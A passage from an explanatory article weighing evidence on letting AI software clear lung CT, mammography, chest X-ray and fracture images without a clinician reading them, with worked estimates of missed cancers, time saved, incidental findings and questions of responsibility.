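| Scans wrongly called negative | 31 (0.8%) | 407 (11.1%) |
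| Missed referrals, of 102 | 3 | 12 |

This is strong evidence that the software is good at the trial's task. But most of the radiologists' 407 errors concerned nodules of 100 to 300 mm³. A radiologist could have seen such a nodule, measured it as 95 mm³ and called the scan negative, so the number of missed referrals is the fairer comparison.

The two error counts also add up to the study's total of 438. Either the software and the radiologists never made the same mistake, or the panel examined only the scans on which they disagreed. The second explanation seems much more likely, and it would mean that some findings that both missed are absent from both counts.

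*Potential for AI as first reader in lung cancer screening* (Balbi, 2026) used 4,104 scans from the Italian BioMILD trial and found that 99.8% of negative results were correct for both software and people. Letting the software clear the negative scans would have cut radiologists' reading by 74.7%. But only 6.0% of the software's positive results were correct, compared with 13.1% for people, so radiologists would still need to read the scans it marked positive.

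In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, software missed or underrated 29 findings among 990 women. None of the 29 was a cancer treated during the study. All 29 counted as negative under newer European criteria, so a program's miss rate depends partly on the guideline used to judge it.

### Why the saving ranges from 15% to 79%

Radiologists in a South Korean simulation would have skipped far fewer scans. AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?* describes how Meesun Lee and colleagues in Seoul used scans from 366 people. One of five readers had interpreted each scan with and without software. The researchers then calculated what the results would have been if radiologists had opened only the scans that the software marked as positive.

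*What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?* (Hall, 2025) describes a simulation in which software read some scans without a clinician. Clinicians would have had 15.3% fewer scans to read, and mean reading time would have fallen from 164 to 143 seconds per scan. The share of people recalled would also have fallen slightly, to 20.8%. Few of the participants had lung cancer, so the simulation provides little evidence about missed tumours.

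The researchers also simulated using the software as a backup, with radiologists looking again at any scan it rated as more serious than they had. This happened for 38.8% of scans and raised the mean reading time to 225 seconds, so it would not relieve a shortage of radiologists.

Much of the gap between 15% and 79% probably comes from how each program defined a negative scan. The British analysis ignored nodules under 100 mm³. Many people have nodules that small, so a stricter definition leaves fewer scans to clear.

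*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an early breast study, shows the same trade-off within one program. Clearing low-scoring exams cut reading by 17% and excluded 1% of the cancers when the score cutoff was low, but cut reading by 47% and excluded 7% when it was higher.

The share of reading time saved can also be smaller than the share of images left unread, because normal images are quicker to read. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software tagged 56.7% of German mammograms as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of those and 67 seconds on each of the others, so the tagged mammograms took up only about 43% of the reading time. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than one without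 AI.

All the lung studies are calculations based on scans that people also read, so no patient was sent home on the software's result alone. Geppert and colleagues rated all 11 studies in their review of lung screening software at high risk of bias. A programme that wants clinicians to stop reading scans the software marks as negative will need better evidence than that.

### What happens in 10,000 scans

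If 10,000 people had a screening CT and 100 of them had lung cancer, software with 97% sensitivity that cleared 7,500 scans would clear 3 people with cancer, and no person would look at their scans. In 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN, the software missed about 3% of referrals and radiologists missed about 12%. If the same rates applied to cancers, radiologists reading all 10,000 scans would miss 12 of the 100 cancers.

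That makes the software look four times as safe, but 3 and 12 aren't the totals to compare. Radiologists still read the other 2,500 scans, and they can still miss cancers there. The result depends on whether they see the software's marks. Suppose that with the marks, they miss only 5% of the cancers that the software has flagged (an invented figure):

| Arrangement | Cancers nobody looks for | Cancers a radiologist misses | Total missed, of 100 |
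|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads all scans, no software | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Software clears 7,500, radiologist reads the rest without marks | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Software clears 7,500, radiologist reads the rest with marks | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Radiologist reads all scans with marks | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The last row assumes that the radiologist finds one of the three unmarked cancers, about the same share as readers found in Taib's mammogram experiment.

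Clearing scans does not find cancers, so all of the improvement from 12 to 8 comes from the marks on the scans that radiologists still read. A programme could get the same improvement without clearing any scans. Clearing saves radiologists the time it would take to read the 7,500 scans, which is about 340 hours at 164 seconds each, and somewhat less in practice because normal scans are quicker to read. In this example, radiologists would find one extra lung cancer by reading those scans.

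In 340 hours, radiologists could report many overdue scans from people with symptoms, and would very probably find more than one cancer. This is the best argument for letting software clear screening scans, and it doesn't require the software to be better than a radiologist.

It leaves out everything else a chest CT shows, including the heart, large blood vessels, spine and upper abdomen. Suppose that 1 in 100 people with cleared scans has another serious condition, such as a dangerously widened aorta, and that a radiologist would notice 80% of these. Then 60 people would miss a diagnosis, compared with one for lung cancer. These figures are invented too, but the missed diagnoses of other diseases could easily outweigh the missed cancers.

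In VJOncology's *Can AI replace radiologists in lung cancer screening programs?*, Rozemarijn Vliegenthart, a radiologist in Groningen, says she expects radiologists to remain essential because software can't yet detect every kind of abnormality on lung screening scans. A supporter could answer that people attend screening to be checked for lung cancer, and that some chance findings, such as harmless cysts, lead only to worry and needless tests. But other chance findings, such as an abnormality in the aorta, can matter to the patient's health.

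### Software that writes the whole report

A company that wants its software to report images without a clinician can't have it check only for nodules. Someone who has a chest X-ray because of a cough may have pneumonia, a collapsed lung, heart failure or a tumour, and a report of "normal" has to exclude all of them.

Europe already allows software to report some images without a clinician. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark in 2022 to report without a radiologist on chest X-rays that show no abnormality, and Vara's software may now do the same for normal breast screening examinations. Both products leave anything that may be abnormal to a person. This division is sensible because normal reports are much alike, while an X-ray with an abnormality needs a description and often a recommendation.

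Excluding many diseases at once is harder than excluding one, because the errors add up. *Doctor’s Orders* tested commercial chest X-ray software on 477 patients and seven kinds of finding. At a cautious setting, an all-clear for a single finding was correct 99.42% of the time on average. If the errors were independent, all seven all-clears would be correct for

0.9942⁷ = 0.96

or 96% of patients. About one in 25 would have something that the software had ruled out.

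The study's combined result, at a less cautious setting, was worse. The software correctly cleared 62 patients (13%), whose X-rays a hospital relying on it would not have to read, but it missed a finding in 35 (7.3%). It also raised at least one false alarm in 364 patients. This was a general product with adjustable thresholds. Software built only to recognise normal X-rays can probably do better, but it will still have to trade reading saved against findings missed.

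Letting software clear fracture X-rays without a clinician looks less promising than letting it clear lung scans, because a much larger share of patients have the condition. In the lung example, 3 of 7,500 cleared people have cancer, or one in 2,500. In the earlier fracture example, 20 of the 740 patients the software left unmarked had a fracture, or one in 37. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would reduce this to 6 of 646, about one in 108, but would double the number of false alarms.

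(A missed fracture is usually less serious than a missed cancer, and the patient still has a wrist that hurts. That helps only if somebody examines the wrist and is willing to doubt the result.)

The main fracture trials under way, SAMURAI in Britain and the Salzburg-led trial in Austria, test software as an aid to clinicians, so neither can show what happens to patients when nobody reads the X-rays that the software clears.

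### What a PET denoiser already decides

This dispute seems relevant to PET denoising too. A physician reads every image and signs the report, but the software has already changed the image by then, and nobody has approved those changes for that patient.

PET noise removal software alters millions of pixel values, too many for a physician to review the way they can accept or reject three boxes marking possible nodules on a chest CT. The hospital approves the software once, when it buys the product and chooses a strength setting, and from then on the software acts on every scan.

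A denoiser that erases a faint lesion has much the same effect as a first reader that wrongly clears a scan, because either way the physician never sees the evidence. Hospitals should therefore ask makers of denoisers how many lesions their products erase, just as they would ask makers of lung screening filters how many cancers they miss.

Denoising has one advantage over letting software clear scans that nobody opens. A physician still sees the rest of the body and the CT, and may notice a second lesion or an unrelated disease. However, a lung scan cleared by software stays intact in PACS, so a radiologist can re-read it a year later. If the hospital shortened the PET scan, the missing counts were never recorded and can't be recovered.

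### Shared mistakes, rare diseases and responsibility

Opponents of autonomous reading worry that a program used in a hundred hospitals will make the same mistake in all of them. If the software overlooks a patient's nodule this year, the same software may read next year's scan and miss it again, whereas a different radiologist might spot it. One possible remedy, mentioned in the Norwegian study, is to have two AI models read the examinations. This would help only if the two models fail on different images, and models trained on similar data may not.

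Supporters can reply that human mistakes overlap too, since a faint nodule is hard for everyone. If the radiologist would have missed the same three cancers as the software, leaving those scans unread does no additional harm. Overlapping mistakes therefore make the clinician's absence less harmful when software clears scans, although they are a drawback when software replaces one of two readers, because the pair then catches less.

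Rare diseases are difficult because the software may have been trained on few examples of them, or none. The cautious solution is to clear only images that look clearly normal and refer anything unfamiliar to a clinician. This can work. *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow* (Jiang, 2026) examined a harmless type of nodule, found next to the folds between the lobes of the lung, that the software can't distinguish from other nodules. The software sends the larger ones to the radiologist, and the effect on workload was negligible. But the software may not flag a disease as unfamiliar if it resembles nothing the software was built to find.

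People are also good at discarding false alarms. In a British breast study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, software working as an additional reader flagged 1,345 examinations. Senior readers recalled only 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. They reviewed most of the examinations at least as fast as they would a routine mammogram. If the software had made the decision, 1,290 more women would have been recalled. The argument that clinicians make good software worse therefore applies, if at all, to its negative results.

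It is also unclear who would be responsible for a scan that no clinician reads. American public insurance pays for a radiology examination only if a licensed physician makes the final read, and British radiation law very probably requires a person to evaluate each image. Supporters can reasonably argue that a signature protects nobody if the clinician only glances at the scan for a few seconds, and that the hospital could take responsibility for scans the software clears.

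To do that, the hospital would have to find out when the software is wrong. It would no longer have a clinician's report to compare with each cleared scan, and re-reading a random sample would usually miss the errors. With 3 cancers among 7,500 cleared scans, a sample of 200 would contain one of them only about 8% of the time. Matching cleared scans with later cancer diagnoses would find more of the misses, but only after those patients' tumours had been found in some other way.
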